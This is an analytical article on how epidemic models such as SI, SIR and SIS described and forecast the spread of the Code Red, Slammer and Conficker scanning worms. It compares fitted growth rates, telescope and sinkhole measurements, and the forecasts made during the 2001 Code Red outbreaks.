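# How well epidemic models predicted the Code Red, Slammer and Conficker worms

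## How scanning worms spread and how the equations describe them

A computer worm is a program that copies itself between machines on a network. A scanning worm finds its targets by probing network addresses for machines with a particular flaw, so it can spread without anyone opening an attachment or clicking a link. Researchers have unusually good records of three scanning worms. Code Red spread through web servers in July 2001, Slammer through database servers in January 2003, and Conficker through Windows machines of all kinds from November 2008. Researchers described all three with equations that epidemiologists had developed for infectious disease, and those equations often match the recorded curves closely. However, a close match after the event is much weaker evidence for a model than a correct prediction made beforehand, so the two need to be judged separately.

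Kephart, White and Chess of IBM applied epidemic models to computer viruses between 1991 and 1993, before any of these worms appeared (Zou, Gong and Towsley, *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, 2002). Those viruses spread largely on shared disks, so a machine could infect only the machines its users exchanged software with. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) attributes the viruses' slower-than-exponential spread to this restriction. A machine infected with a scanning worm can try any address directly, so the simplest epidemic equations suit scanning worms better than they suited those viruses.

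*Modeling the Spread of Active Worms*, by Chen, Gao and Kwiat, describes a cycle in which the worm on an infected machine picks an address and sends a probe. If a machine there has the flaw, the worm exploits it and transfers a copy of itself, which starts the same search. If the address is unused or the machine lacks the flaw, the worm loses only time. Owners interrupt the cycle by rebooting, cleaning or patching their machines, though a machine that is only rebooted may be infected again.

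### From one random probe to a growth curve

Internet addresses of the common type (IPv4) are 32-bit numbers, so there are 2^32 of them, or about 4.3 billion. Let N be the vulnerable population, meaning all the machines the worm could infect. A probe sent to a random address hits any given machine with probability 1/2^32, and hits some vulnerable machine with probability N/2^32. An infected machine that sends s probes per second therefore finds, on average,

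K = sN/2^32

vulnerable machines per second. K is the initial compromise rate: the number of new machines one infected machine infects per unit of time while almost all targets are still uninfected.

As the outbreak grows, more and more probes land on machines that already carry the worm. If a is the infected fraction of the vulnerable population, only a share 1 − a of the hits produces a new infection. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, did the bookkeeping for a short interval dt. There are Na infected machines, each infects K(1 − a)dt others, and so N da = (Na)K(1 − a)dt. Dividing by N gives

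da/dt = Ka(1 − a).

This is the SI model, in which every machine is either susceptible or infected and infection is permanent. Its solution is the logistic curve

a = e^(K(t − T)) / (1 + e^(K(t − T))),

where T is the moment at which half the vulnerable machines carry the worm. While a is small, the factor 1 − a is nearly 1 and growth is exponential, with a doubling time of ln 2/K, or roughly 0.69/K. Later the curve bends over and flattens at saturation, when the worm has run out of targets.

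K is proportional to N, the number of vulnerable machines, so N affects how fast a worm spreads even though, as Staniford and colleagues remark, the speed in the equation as written depends only on K. Doubling the number of vulnerable machines doubles the chance that each probe finds one, which halves the doubling time. Patching before an outbreak therefore reduces the number of machines that can be infected and also slows the spread among them. If K changes between two outbreaks of the same worm, the change can be used to estimate the change in N. Staniford and colleagues interpreted the slower growth of Code Red in this way when it returned in August 2001.

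Suppose 430,000 machines are vulnerable to a hypothetical worm, so that about one random probe in 10,000 hits one of them, and each infected machine sends 10 probes a second. Then K is 10/10,000 = 0.001 per second, or 3.6 per hour. The doubling time is 0.69/0.001, about 690 seconds, or eleven and a half minutes. Starting from a single infected machine, the worm reaches half the population in ln(430,000)/K, or 3 hours 36 minutes. Going from half to 90% takes another ln(9)/K, about 37 minutes.

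| Time since release | Infected machines | Share of the vulnerable population |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | almost none |
| 1 h 55 min | 1,000 | 0.2% |
| 2 h 34 min | 10,000 | 2.3% |
| 3 h 36 min | 215,000 | 50% |
| 4 h 13 min | 387,000 | 90% |
| 4 h 53 min | 425,700 | 99% |

Infecting the first 10,000 machines takes more than half of the time needed to reach 90%. Staniford and colleagues saw the same slow start in Code Red and pointed out that an attacker could skip most of it by preparing a list of vulnerable machines in advance. In the invented case, releasing the worm on ten machines instead of one would make every later row of the table occur 38 minutes sooner without changing the shape of the curve. Chance can also shift the curve in time. The equation describes average behaviour, which is a reliable guide for thousands of machines but a poor one for one or two, and here the first infected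 machine takes 17 minutes on average to find its first victim. A modeller who knows K exactly can therefore still be wrong about the clock time of the outbreak by tens of minutes, so in practice modellers estimate T from the data.

### What the SI model leaves out

The derivation assumes uniform mixing, a constant K, a fixed N and no removal. Staniford and colleagues stated all four assumptions and called the constant K an approximation.

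Uniform mixing means that every infected machine is equally likely to hit every vulnerable one. Firewalls violate this assumption, and so do worms that probe nearby addresses more often. Code Red II, an unrelated program that appeared in August 2001, sent only one probe in eight to addresses across the whole Internet and the rest to addresses near its own. Staniford and colleagues judged this kind of spread much harder to analyse mathematically. The assumption also fails if the worm's random number generator doesn't work properly. The first version of Code Red started the generator in every copy from the same seed, so all copies tried the same addresses in the same order, and the growth was linear instead of exponential.

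K must be the same for every machine and at every moment, but it can vary enormously between machines. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports an average of about 4,000 scans per second per copy of the worm early in that outbreak, and 26,000 from one source. These differences are a less serious problem than change over time, because random probes hit fast and slow machines alike and an average rate can stand in for the mixture. If the worm's own traffic clogs the network, K falls during the outbreak, and no single value will describe the whole curve.

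Keeping N fixed means assuming that nobody patches an uninfected machine or switches one off for the night during the outbreak. Moore, Shannon and claffy found in *Code-Red* that the number of active Code Red infections followed the business day, rising sharply around eight in the morning local time and falling in the afternoon and evening. The last assumption, that an infected machine stays infected, causes little error for a worm that infects nearly all vulnerable machines within minutes, but the error grows the longer the outbreak lasts.

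None of the equations accounts for the worm author's intentions, such as when the worm should stop spreading. Code Red was programmed to stop at midnight Universal Time at the end of 19 July. Zou and colleagues note that only someone who reads the code can predict such a stop.

### Removal and reinfection

The SIR model allows infected machines to be removed permanently, through cleaning, patching or disconnection, at a removal rate γ, the share of infected machines removed per unit of time. With S susceptible, I infected and R removed machines, the equations are dS/dt = −KSI/N, dI/dt = KSI/N − γI and dR/dt = γI. Infections increase only while S/N is greater than γ/K, so there is no outbreak if that condition fails at the start. The ratio K/γ is the reproduction number, which *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) defines as the average number of infections that one case causes in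 a fully susceptible population. An outbreak needs it to be above one. For the invented worm, defenders would have to remove infected machines within 17 minutes on average to prevent an outbreak. If they took an hour, the reproduction number would be 3.6, the doubling time would lengthen only from 11.5 minutes to 16, and the number of infected machines would peak once 28% of the population remained susceptible, then fall towards zero. Infections eventually die out in the SIR model whatever the parameters, because every infected machine is eventually removed. *Dynamical patterns of epidemic outbreaks in complex heterogeneous networks* mentions an exception, when there is a steady supply of new susceptible machines.

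Only a small fraction of known computer viruses ever turned up in real incidents. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence*, published before any of the three worms existed, attributes this partly to many of them being below the threshold. Zou and colleagues thought the SIR model was still too simple for scanning worms, because people patch susceptible machines as well as infected ones, and the equations above remove only the infected ones. Their two-factor model also removes susceptible machines and lets the infection rate fall.

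In the SIS model, a cleaned machine immediately becomes susceptible again, so the equation for the infected fraction becomes da/dt = Ka(1 − a) − γa. *Analysis, Prediction, and Control of Epidemics* (2021) explains that if K is greater than γ, infection settles at a steady level of 1 − γ/K. Chen and colleagues give an example with an infection rate of 5 and a cleaning rate of 1 per time step, which gives a steady level of 80%. Their own model, which advances in whole steps and lets a new copy start scanning only at the next step, settles at 47.5% with the same rates. Most of that gap comes from the coarse time step, since a cleaning rate of 1 disinfects every machine at each step. Even so, the gap is a reason not to take a computed steady level too literally.

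Zou and colleagues rejected the SIS model for a single worm, arguing that cleaning or patching a machine probably makes it immune. Patching does, but rebooting a machine infected with Code Red removed the worm, which was stored only in memory, and left the flaw in place. Moore and colleagues report that many machines were reinfected while their owners were applying the patch. Real outbreaks include recovery both with and without immunity, in proportions that depend on what owners do.

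The choice between SIR and SIS determines whether a model predicts that a worm will eventually die out or persist. Even an excellent fit to the first hours of an outbreak cannot show which model is right, because both reduce to the same equation when few machines are infected, exponential growth at the rate K − γ.

### Counting infected machines from a distance

Nobody can inspect every machine on the Internet, so researchers infer the number of infected ones from traffic. One tool for this is the network telescope, a block of unused Internet addresses. Legitimate traffic has no reason to go there, but a worm that picks addresses at random will probe it. Engineers label a block by the number of leading bits that all its addresses share. A /8 (read "slash eight") holds one address in 256, and a /16 holds one in 65,536. A /8 telescope therefore receives one in every 256 random probes, and its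 operators multiply by 256 to estimate the total number of probes.

A network telescope's size strongly affects how soon it detects a worm and how accurately it tracks the spread. Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2004), in *Network Telescopes*, calculated how long a machine sending 10 probes a second goes unnoticed. On average, it first hits a /8 after 25.6 seconds, a /16 after 1.8 hours and a /24 after more than 19 days. They then simulated an outbreak like Code Red among 360,000 vulnerable machines. The count of distinct infected addresses from the /8 closely matched the true curve, but the count from the /16 lagged behind it and lost the logistic shape. An SI model fitted to the /16 count would therefore reflect the telescope's limitations as well as the worm's spread.

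The number of scans arriving per hour avoids this delay because it is proportional to the number of machines infected at that moment. Staniford and colleagues fitted their Code Red curve to scan rates for this reason, and in the simulations of Moore and colleagues, scan counts gave good fits even on a /24. But in the formula for expected scans, the probe rate s and the population N appear only as a product, so scan counts alone cannot distinguish many slow machines from a few fast ones. Counting addresses can separate the two, but is subject to the distortions just described. Moore and colleagues add that their first fits to address counts from real worms were much worse than those from simulated worms.

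Researchers must also choose whether to count the machines active now or all those seen so far. A running total can never fall, so even if owners are cleaning their machines, it will climb and level off much as an SI curve does. Testing the SI model against such a total therefore won't reveal the removal that the model ignores.

Researchers had a second way to measure Conficker, because infected machines tried every day to contact 250 newly generated domain names for instructions. Defenders worked out how the worm generated the names, took legal control of the domains and directed the contacts to their own servers, called sinkholes, which log the address and time of each contact. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, used sinkhole logs from February 2009 to September 2014. Most infected machines made contact about once a day, so these logs cover most of the infected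 population rather than a sample of its probes. The logs miss machines behind firewalls that block the contact, and they show false, sudden drops in the number of infected machines whenever the servers were down.

Both instruments record addresses, which are a poor guide to the number of infected machines. Many Internet providers change their customers' addresses from time to time, so one infected machine can appear under several. Between 2 and 16 August 2001, Moore and colleagues observed two million addresses spreading Code Red, but at most 143,000 were active in any ten minutes. In some parts of the network, the total number of infected addresses was up to fifteen times the number active at once. The two-million figure is clearly far too high, although the smaller figure omits machines that were switched off during those ten minutes. Moore and colleagues concluded that address counts are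 unreliable over periods longer than a day. Even daily counts can be wrong. In *How to Count Bots in Longitudinal Datasets of IP Addresses*, Böck, Levin and colleagues cite a study of the Torpig botnet (a network of hijacked machines under common control) in which daily address counts overstated its size by 36.5%.

Changing addresses also distort comparisons between countries. Asghari and colleagues note that a German subscriber's address typically changed every 24 hours, while a Dutch subscriber could keep one for months. A weekly count would therefore have made Germany look far more heavily infected than it was. They instead used the average number of addresses per hour, which understates the total but allows fair comparison of trends. According to Böck and colleagues, the usual remedy is to count over windows of 15 to 60 minutes, but no single window catches every country while its machines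 are switched on.

Shared addresses cause the opposite error. Home routers, offices and some whole providers use network address translation to place many machines behind one public address, and an outside observer counts them as one. Asghari and colleagues left India out of their analysis because its providers did this so widely. The problem has since grown. *One IP address, many users*, written by Giotsas and Fayed for the network company Cloudflare in 2025, reports that a single address may now represent hundreds or even thousands of users. The sizes of the two errors depend on the provider, the country and the length of the count, so they do not reliably cancel, and every value of N in the worm literature is uncertain for this reason.

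### Four grades of success

A model can succeed against such data in four ways, and they deserve very different amounts of credit.

The weakest test of a model is a fit made after the outbreak. The modeller has the whole curve and chooses K, T and the height of the plateau to match it, as Staniford and colleagues did for Code Red's first day. Many processes that start slowly and later reach a limit produce an S-shaped curve, and adjusting three numbers is enough to fit most of them. A good fit shows that the model is compatible with the outbreak, but a bad fit is more informative because it shows that some assumption has failed.

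Carrying parameters from one outbreak to the next tests a model more strictly, because the parameters are fixed before the new data arrive and the prediction can be wrong. The test is less reliable if the outbreaks differ, and N in particular may have changed between them because of patching.

Computing the rate from the worm's code requires no outbreak data. The analyst examines the code to find how the worm chooses addresses and how fast it can send probes, estimates the vulnerable population N from a survey of installed software, and calculates K = sN/2^32, where s is the probe rate. The estimate of N is the least reliable part. Zou and colleagues cite a count of about 6 million web servers running the software that Code Red attacked, and assume that fewer than 2 million were online on 19 July 2001. Network telescopes recorded about 359,000 infected addresses that day. Using 2 million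 for N would have made K more than five times too large and the doubling time too short by the same factor.

The most demanding grade is a real-time forecast, which states while the worm is still spreading how fast it will keep growing and where it will stop. The speed is easier to forecast, because a few doublings during exponential growth are enough to estimate K. The ceiling enters the SI equation only through the factor 1 − a, which at that stage is indistinguishable from 1. Two and a half hours into the invented outbreak, with 10,000 machines infected, the curve would look practically the same whether it would stop at 430,000 machines or at 4 million. To estimate the ceiling, the forecaster also needs the probe rate, s, and can estimate it by counting the probes that reach a large telescope from single machines and scaling up. N is then K × 2^32/s, provided that the worm chooses its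 addresses at random.

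## Code Red on 19 July 2001: the first fit to an Internet-wide outbreak

Code Red attacked a flaw in IIS, Microsoft's web server. The security company eEye published the flaw on 18 June 2001, Microsoft released a patch eight days later, and the worm appeared on 12 July. Maiffret (2001) set out eEye's analysis of the code on 18 July in *Full analysis of the .ida "Code Red" worm*. Each infected server ran 99 threads, or parallel strands of the program, to probe other addresses until the worm's built-in schedule switched them to flooding the White House website with data. The threads generated addresses from fixed seeds, the starting values for a random number generator. Every copy therefore probed the same lists of addresses, and only the copies furthest along could reach new ones.

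Staniford (2001), in *Code-Red: An analytic model of its spread*, expressed this using the SI model. With proper random probing, each copy finds K(1 − a) new machines per hour, but with a fixed seed all the copies together find only that many, so the total climbs slowly and in a straight line. The first version spread faster than this argument implies. Maiffret estimated that one copy could try about half a million addresses a day. If one address in 12,000 belonged to a vulnerable server, as the later outbreak suggests, the leading copy would have found about 42 servers a day, or about 250 in six days. Yet administrators had already reported probes from more than 12,000 different machines. Staniford had assumed that all copies ran at the same speed, so fast machines overtaking the leader may explain some of the gap.

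Moore and colleagues independently confirmed the fixed lists. At their /8 telescope at the University of California, San Diego, they saw machines infected with the first version repeatedly probe the same 23 telescope addresses. They then rebuilt the worm's number generator from the disassembled code, ran it for roughly the first million addresses, and found the same 23 addresses in its output.

At about 10:00 Universal Time (UTC) on 19 July, machines infected with a new version of the worm, which had a properly seeded random-number generator, began probing other addresses. By midnight, when the worm stopped spreading, 359,104 addresses had shown signs of infection. Langdon (2001), replying to Maiffret's post an hour after midnight, reported that attacks had fallen to practically zero, as predicted. That prediction came from reading the worm's code, not from an epidemic model. Analysts disagreed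 about how the code determined when to stop. Maiffret thought the worm checked the hour and would stop spreading at 20:00 UTC, while Moore and colleagues describe a check on the day of the month. The worm was still scanning at full rate after 20:00, which supports Moore and colleagues' account.

### A curve fitted overnight

Ken Eichmann of the Chemical Abstracts Service in Columbus, Ohio, had published hourly counts of the probes reaching the organisation's network. Staniford fitted a logistic curve to them by hand in a spreadsheet and posted the result less than eight hours after the worm stopped. He and two co-authors kept the same fit in their 2002 paper, with the top of the curve scaled to 510,000 scans per hour. The fit has K = 1.8 per hour and T = 11.9, where T is the time at which the worm reached half its final level, shortly before noon on the clock used in the data.

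The table compares the fit with Eichmann's counts. The third column shows the counts minus 13,200 scans per hour, the average before 8 a.m., because web servers receive some unsolicited probes on any day. The fourth column shows the value of the fitted formula at each hour.

| Hour | Scans recorded | Scans above background | Fitted curve | Source addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 13,746 | 500 | 500 | 2,685 |
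| 9 | 16,819 | 3,600 | 2,700 | 3,325 |
| 10 | 36,589 | 23,400 | 16,200 | 7,838 |
| 11 | 116,083 | 102,900 | 84,300 | 26,823 |
| 12 | 295,348 | 282,100 | 277,900 | 68,085 |
| 13 | 466,542 | 453,300 | 448,100 | 103,522 |
| 14 | 520,973 | 507,800 | 498,600 | 113,451 |
| 15 | 513,513 | 500,300 | 508,100 | 115,124 |
| 16 | 513,894 | 500,700 | 509,700 | 90,931 |

From hour 12 onwards, the curve is within 2% of the scans above background. It is much less accurate during the early growth, and is 31% too low at hour 10. This error is hard to see on an ordinary graph because the early values lie so close to the axis. Estimating K separately from each pair of neighbouring hours between 9 and 13 gives values from about 1.6 to 2.0, so 1.8 is a fair average, but its second digit is unreliable.

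Later that day, Staniford (2001) reported in *CodeRed* that data from three sites all agreed with a rate of about 1.8, which makes it unlikely that the Ohio network was unusual. However, all three sites observed the same outbreak, so their agreement does not show whether the model would describe another one.

The fit did lead to one testable inference that went beyond the data. When Staniford wrote the first post, the only version with a published disassembly used a fixed seed. The fitted curve, extended backwards, showed almost no probing in the early hours of 19 July, so the worm responsible could not have been running for days. A fixed seed also could not have produced such a rapid rise. Staniford concluded that someone had released a new version that morning with a corrected random number generator, and disassembly of the new code later confirmed this.

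Staniford and colleagues also judged that the worm had come close to saturation, with few vulnerable servers left to infect, because the scan rate had stopped rising a few hours before midnight. The curve alone cannot establish this, because a scan rate also levels off if owners disconnect machines as fast as the worm infects new ones, or if congestion slows the probes. Zou and colleagues later argued that only about 60% of the vulnerable servers were infected that day.

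### Counting addresses instead of scans

Moore and colleagues used a different quantity, the running total of addresses seen spreading the worm. They compared it with a logistic curve with K = 1.6 per hour, a midpoint at 16:00 UTC and a ceiling of 360,000, and described the match as reasonable "on the surface". If the Ohio hours are local time in Columbus, as Staniford first believed, the Ohio midpoint of 11.9 is 15:54 UTC, which agrees well with theirs. The 2002 paper labels the same hours as US Central time, which would put the Ohio midpoint an hour later.

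Counts of infected addresses lag behind the outbreak, unlike scan rates. If a monitor receives probes from each infected machine at an average rate of λ per hour, then during exponential growth at rate K it has detected only a share λ/(λ + K) of the infected machines. A /8 telescope has λ of about 155 if each machine sends 11 probes per second, all to different addresses, and it has then detected 99% of them. Two /16 networks together have λ of about 1.2, and with K = 1.6 they have detected only 43%. The smaller monitor's count still grows at the right rate, but it starts lower and levels off later because it is still adding machines infected earlier.

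*The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)* (Moore and Shannon, 2001) shows this effect with three sets of data from the same day. The count from the full /8 record rose most steeply. The counts from a sample of the /8's traffic and from two /16 networks at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory rose more slowly. The smaller networks did eventually detect most of the outbreak. *How to 0wn the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002), the slides of a talk, reports 300,000 infected machines seen from two /16 networks.

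At 16:30 UTC a campus router began to block the worm's traffic before it reached the /8 monitor, leaving Moore and colleagues with only the sampled record and the two /16 networks. The /8 monitor, their best source, therefore covered almost all the growth up to the midpoint, but the data on how growth slowed and infections neared their maximum came from the weaker sources.

Moore and colleagues attributed the gaps between the data and the model near the top of the curve to the midnight cutoff and to machines that owners had repaired or isolated. Both explanations are plausible, but repairs can affect a running total only indirectly, by leaving fewer machines to spread the worm or catch it. The change of instruments probably contributed too. Moore and colleagues also thought the worm would have infected more machines if it had not stopped at midnight. This is a little more cautious than the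 conclusion of Staniford and colleagues, who inferred from the scan rate that the worm had infected nearly all the vulnerable machines.

### Does the code give the same K?

The fitted values imply doubling times of 23 minutes (K = 1.8) and 26 minutes (K = 1.6). *Inside the Slammer Worm* later gave 37 minutes for Code Red, which implies a K of only 1.1. The July data suggest the worm spread faster. With K at 1.1, scans in the Ohio data would have tripled between hours 9 and 10, but they rose more than sixfold. Moore and colleagues' address counts also show a peak above 2,000 new infections per minute. The SI model puts the peak at KN/4, which is about 1,650 per minute for 359,000 machines and K = 1.1.

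The worm's code allows a rough check that neither group published and that does not depend on the shape of either curve. *Worm Attack Rate* (Levy, 2001) explains that each thread of the original worm waited for a connection to succeed or time out before trying another address. Most addresses never answer, so the timeout largely determines how fast the worm scans. *CodeRedII* (Maiffret, 2001) states that the worm could infect only servers running Windows 2000. By default, according to Microsoft's *TcpMaxConnectRetransmissions*, that system waits 3 seconds for an answer, repeats the request and waits 6, then repeats it again and waits 12, for a total of 21 seconds. Microsoft's *TCP Initial Retransmission Timer Adjustment Added to Windows NT 4.0* gives the same total for that older system.

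With 99 threads, an infected server therefore tries 99/21, or about 4.7, addresses per second, and

K = 4.7 × 3,600 × 359,000 / 2^32 ≈ 1.4 per hour.

This is probably slightly low, because some addresses accept or refuse a connection at once, which frees the thread sooner. K would be 1.6 if 11% of addresses did so and 1.8 if 21% did. Maiffret's estimate of half a million addresses a day, from a test on a very slow network, equals 5.8 per second, which gives a K of 1.7.

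Moore and colleagues observed roughly 11 probes per second from each infected machine, a rate that is harder to reconcile with the fits. If every probe had gone to a new address, K would have been 3.3 and the outbreak would have doubled every 13 minutes. In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated a similar worm, with 10 probes per second and 360,000 vulnerable machines, which infected 55% of them within four hours on average. The real worm reached its midpoint about six hours after the telescope first detected it.

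Repeated packets could explain most of the discrepancy. Windows sends three connection requests to an address that doesn't reply, and a telescope never replies, so it receives all three. If the 11 probes per second are individual packets, each machine was trying only about 3.7 addresses per second. The timeout calculation implies 14 packets per second, which is reasonably close to 11.

| Basis of the estimate | Addresses tried per second | K per hour | Doubling time |
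|---|---|---|---|
| Fit to scan rates (Staniford and colleagues) | – | 1.8 | 23 min |
| Fit to address counts (Moore and colleagues) | – | 1.6 | 26 min |
| 99 threads with a 21-second timeout | 4.7 | 1.4 | 29 min |
| Maiffret's test | 5.8 | 1.7 | 24 min |
| 11 probes per second, all to new addresses | 11 | 3.3 | 13 min |
| 11 packets per second, three to each address | 3.7 | 1.1 | 38 min |

The last row is very close to the 37-minute doubling time, though this may be a coincidence. Together, the estimates make a K between 1.4 and 1.8 credible for 19 July. They support that range better than a curve that appears to fit well would on its own, because the timeout calculation uses only the number of vulnerable machines from the outbreak.

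### The ceiling came from the data

Neither fit predicted how far the worm would spread. Both groups chose their maximums, 510,000 scans per hour and 360,000 addresses, after the worm had stopped, using the levels at which the data had flattened.

Eichmann's counts show how a forecast made during the outbreak might have performed. After hour 11, a logistic curve drawn through the latest three hourly values, with the background subtracted, would have had a K of 2.0 and a ceiling of 233,000 scans per hour, less than half the level at which the rate settled. An hour later, the same method would have given a K of 1.7 and a ceiling of 471,000, about 6% too low. The estimate of speed was usable both times, but the estimate of the ceiling became useful only once the scan rate had passed half its final level.

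Calculating the vulnerable population as N = K × 2^32/s avoids the wait, but the answer depends on what counts as a probe. With K = 1.8 per hour and s = 11 addresses per second, the formula gives 195,000 machines. If the 11 probes are packets and each address receives three, it gives 586,000. The recorded total was 359,000, so a forecaster who had measured the growth rate correctly could still have estimated 164,000 machines too few or 227,000 too many.

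## Code Red's return on 1 August 2001: forecasts that could be checked

Code Red followed a monthly schedule, so people could forecast a second outbreak. The worm spread from the 1st to the 19th of each month, flooded a White House address until the 27th and then lay idle in memory. It could still infect unpatched servers after 19 July, but the new copy became dormant immediately if the machine's date was correct. Analysts disagreed about what the infected machines would do when the month changed. CERT/CC (2001), the computer emergency centre at Carnegie Mellon University, based its forecast on machines with wrong clocks, which had never stopped probing. From 1 August, these machines would again find servers on which the worm would run. Gibson (2001), in *The Register, Vmyths & My Code Red Advisory*, argued that one machine with a wrong clock was enough to restart exponential growth at midnight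 UTC. Maiffret told him that eEye had logs of about 2,000 such machines.

### Warnings before midnight

In an advisory first released on 26 July, CERT/CC expected the worm to restart at 00:00 UTC on 1 August and to compromise nearly all vulnerable systems by 2 August. It estimated that the worm could infect them from a single machine in under 18 hours. This roughly matches the worm's speed in July. With K = 1.6 per hour and 359,000 vulnerable machines, the SI model takes 16 hours to go from one infected machine to all but one infected.

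The public warnings were mostly about damage. On 29 July, CERT/CC, Microsoft, the FBI's National Infrastructure Protection Center and five other bodies warned in *Public Alert about the Code Red worm* (2001) that the worm's scanning would slow the Internet and could cause "sporadic but widespread outages". At a press conference the next day, they warned of a dramatic slowdown, according to Microsoft's *Government and Industry Groups Warn “Code Red” Internet Worm Ready for Serious Strike* (2001).

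Some private forecasters gave numbers. Chris Rouland of the security company Internet Security Systems told the Los Angeles Times, in *'Code Red' Unleashed on the Web*, that the worm would grow slowly and take 36 hours to reach its maximum impact. Russ Cooper of TruSecure told the Associated Press that it could infect half a million to a million computers within three days and cause "a meltdown" (Hopper, 2001, *Continued warnings despite 'Code Red' worm anti-climax*). Gibson was confident that the worm would return but doubted that it would harm the Internet, which he thought could carry the probes of millions of infected servers.

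Cooper's range was well above the 359,000 addresses infected in July, and published estimates of the vulnerable population were little help in judging it. Meinel's *Code Red: Worm Assault on the Web* (2001) inferred at least four million vulnerable servers from a survey of web sites by the company Netcraft. BBC News' *The year of the web worm* (2002) cited Netcraft figures of 3.5 million servers running IIS, of which about 35%, or 1.2 million, were vulnerable. With either estimate as N, the SI model would have greatly overestimated the number of infections.

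### The first day

Dave Goldsmith of the satellite company Intelsat counted 92 web probes at his site in the first hour after the restart, 74 in the second and 13,085 in the eleventh. During the earliest of these hours, on the evening of 31 July in America, the Los Angeles Times reported that the feared disruption had not happened, and the headline on Hopper's story called the worm an anticlimax. Both were right at the time, but probes at Intelsat were about to grow by some 75% an hour, so the quiet evening was not evidence that the worm had failed.

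Moore and colleagues counted about 275,000 infected addresses by the end of 1 August UTC. New infections peaked in the hour after 14:00 UTC, when 29,710 addresses appeared, and were almost as frequent in the next hour. The count then began to level off.

CERT/CC was therefore right about the restart and roughly right about the day by which the worm would run short of targets. Rouland correctly expected slower growth than in July, but his estimate of 36 hours was about twice as long as the worm took to approach saturation. The estimate may have been more accurate if by "impact" he meant the number of machines active at once, which depended on working hours and could have peaked the next day. Cooper was wrong about both the number of machines and the meltdown.

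The general slowdown did not happen. BBC News also reported that the web monitoring company Keynote Systems blamed the slow traffic of 19 July on a fire in a Baltimore rail tunnel, which had cut major network cables. But there were local problems. In *Information Security*, Rhodes (2001) told a congressional subcommittee of reported outages among customers of the telephone company Qwest and delayed deliveries at FedEx, which he attributed to the Code Red worms.

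The warnings may have prevented some of the damage they forecast. The FBI's centre argued this in a 3 August statement, reproduced in International Information Programs' *Malicious Software Still Threatens, but Crisis Averted* (2001), and pointed to more than a million patches installed within a week. Moore and colleagues found a slower response among servers infected in July. They probed 10,000 of these addresses every day from 24 July, and the patched share rose by only about 1.5% a day until the end of the month. It was 32% before the worm returned and rose to 64% afterwards, so half of the recorded patching came too late to affect the start of the outbreak.

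### Forecasts made while the worm was spreading

At 16:44 UTC on 1 August, k claffy of CAIDA, the San Diego group that ran the /8 telescope, reported in *Code Red growth stats* (2001) that growth had been exponential until about an hour earlier. She could not tell whether it had really levelled off or the monitor was overloaded. By 21:26 UTC she was forecasting that the worm would not reach July's 359,000, because many people had patched. The day's total did stay below that figure, but the forecast was fairly safe by then, since the fastest growth was more than five hours in the past.

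At 17:00 UTC, Staniford (2001), in *Re: CodeRed Activity*, had fitted the SI model to Goldsmith's eleven hourly counts and reported a K of about 0.75 per hour, against 1.6 to 1.8 in July. Assuming that the worm's code was unchanged, he concluded that about 45% as many machines were vulnerable as in July, and he expected saturation "early this afternoon". His timing was good, since the SI model with a midpoint at about 15:00 UTC and a K of 0.7 reaches 97% at 20:00 UTC, or one in the afternoon in California, where he worked.

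That evening, in *CRv2 August 1st dynamics* (2001), Staniford wrote that he had estimated the rate before there was any sign of saturation. The data he used did precede saturation, ending about six hours before his message, but he posted the message after the worm's fastest growth. The exercise therefore supports the method more than it shows that anyone could have had the forecast in time to use it.

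His value of K also looks too high for those data. The SI equation compounds continuously, so growth of 75% an hour corresponds to a K of ln 1.75, or 0.56. July's K of 1.8 was a continuous rate, equivalent to sixfold growth in an hour. Comparing 0.56 with 1.8 would have given 31% as many vulnerable machines as in July, instead of 45%. In *Code Red growth stats*, Bellovin (2001) calculated ratios between successive infection counts from the monitoring site incidents.org. If the samples were hourly, these ratios also suggest a K of 0.5 to 0.6 for most of the growth phase.

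### How many vulnerable machines were left?

Staniford and colleagues later fitted the scan counts from Ohio for 1 August and obtained a K of about 0.7. From the drop in K, they inferred that the number of vulnerable systems was a little less than 40% of July's, and that owners had fixed slightly more than half of the vulnerable systems since then. Roessler (2001), in *Code Red, Virus Growth, and some misunderstandings*, used a K of 1.6 for July and estimated that 2.3 times as many systems were vulnerable in July as in August. The other evidence gives higher figures.

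| Basis of the comparison | August as a share of July |
|---|---|
| Growth of Goldsmith's counts: K of 0.56 against 1.8 | 31% |
| Ohio scans: K of 0.7 against 1.8 (Staniford and colleagues) | 39% |
| K of 0.7 against 1.6 (Roessler) | 44% |
| Peak rate of new addresses, using the SI model | 50% |
| CERT/CC's counts: 150,000 against 250,000 | 60% |
| July's victims not yet patched (Moore and colleagues) | 68% |
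| Addresses infected by midnight (Moore and colleagues) | 77% |

The fourth row uses address counts but does not depend on the total. The SI model's peak rate, KN/4, rises with the square of N because K is proportional to N. The peak was about 30,000 an hour in August, a quarter of July's 120,000, which implies that about half as many machines were vulnerable in August as in July.

The gap between the growth rate and the patch survey is too large for a rough fit to explain. If 68% of the machines had remained vulnerable and everything else had stayed the same, K would have been about 1.2 and the outbreak would have doubled every 34 minutes, but K was 0.7 and it doubled every 59 minutes.

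The address totals are the easiest evidence to discount, because July's count covers about 14 hours of spreading and August's covers 24, which gave infected machines more time to change address and be counted twice. The SI model with K = 0.7 and the observed peak implies about 170,000 vulnerable machines. That leaves some 100,000 of August's addresses unexplained, many of which could be repeat counts of machines that changed address. The total could also be consistent with K if Zou and colleagues were right that the worm had infected only about 60% of vulnerable servers in July. The vulnerable population in July would then have been about 600,000, and 39% to 44% of that is 234,000 to 264,000, close to the August count. In that case, July's flat scan rate would need a cause other than saturation. Neither explanation affects the patch survey.

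The survey's 32% and 64% appear to be shares of the servers that answered, and many addresses gave no usable answer. At the cable provider home.com, 49% of attempts reached an IIS server that Moore and colleagues could classify, 30% timed out and 8% were refused. An owner who had switched off the web server or blocked its port had removed a target without adding to the patched share. If 57% of July's machines were still reachable and 68% of those were unpatched, 39% would have remained vulnerable, which matches the share implied by the growth rate. However, an address also stops answering when its machine moves to a new address, and that machine may still be vulnerable, so the survey can be reconciled with K but doesn't confirm it.

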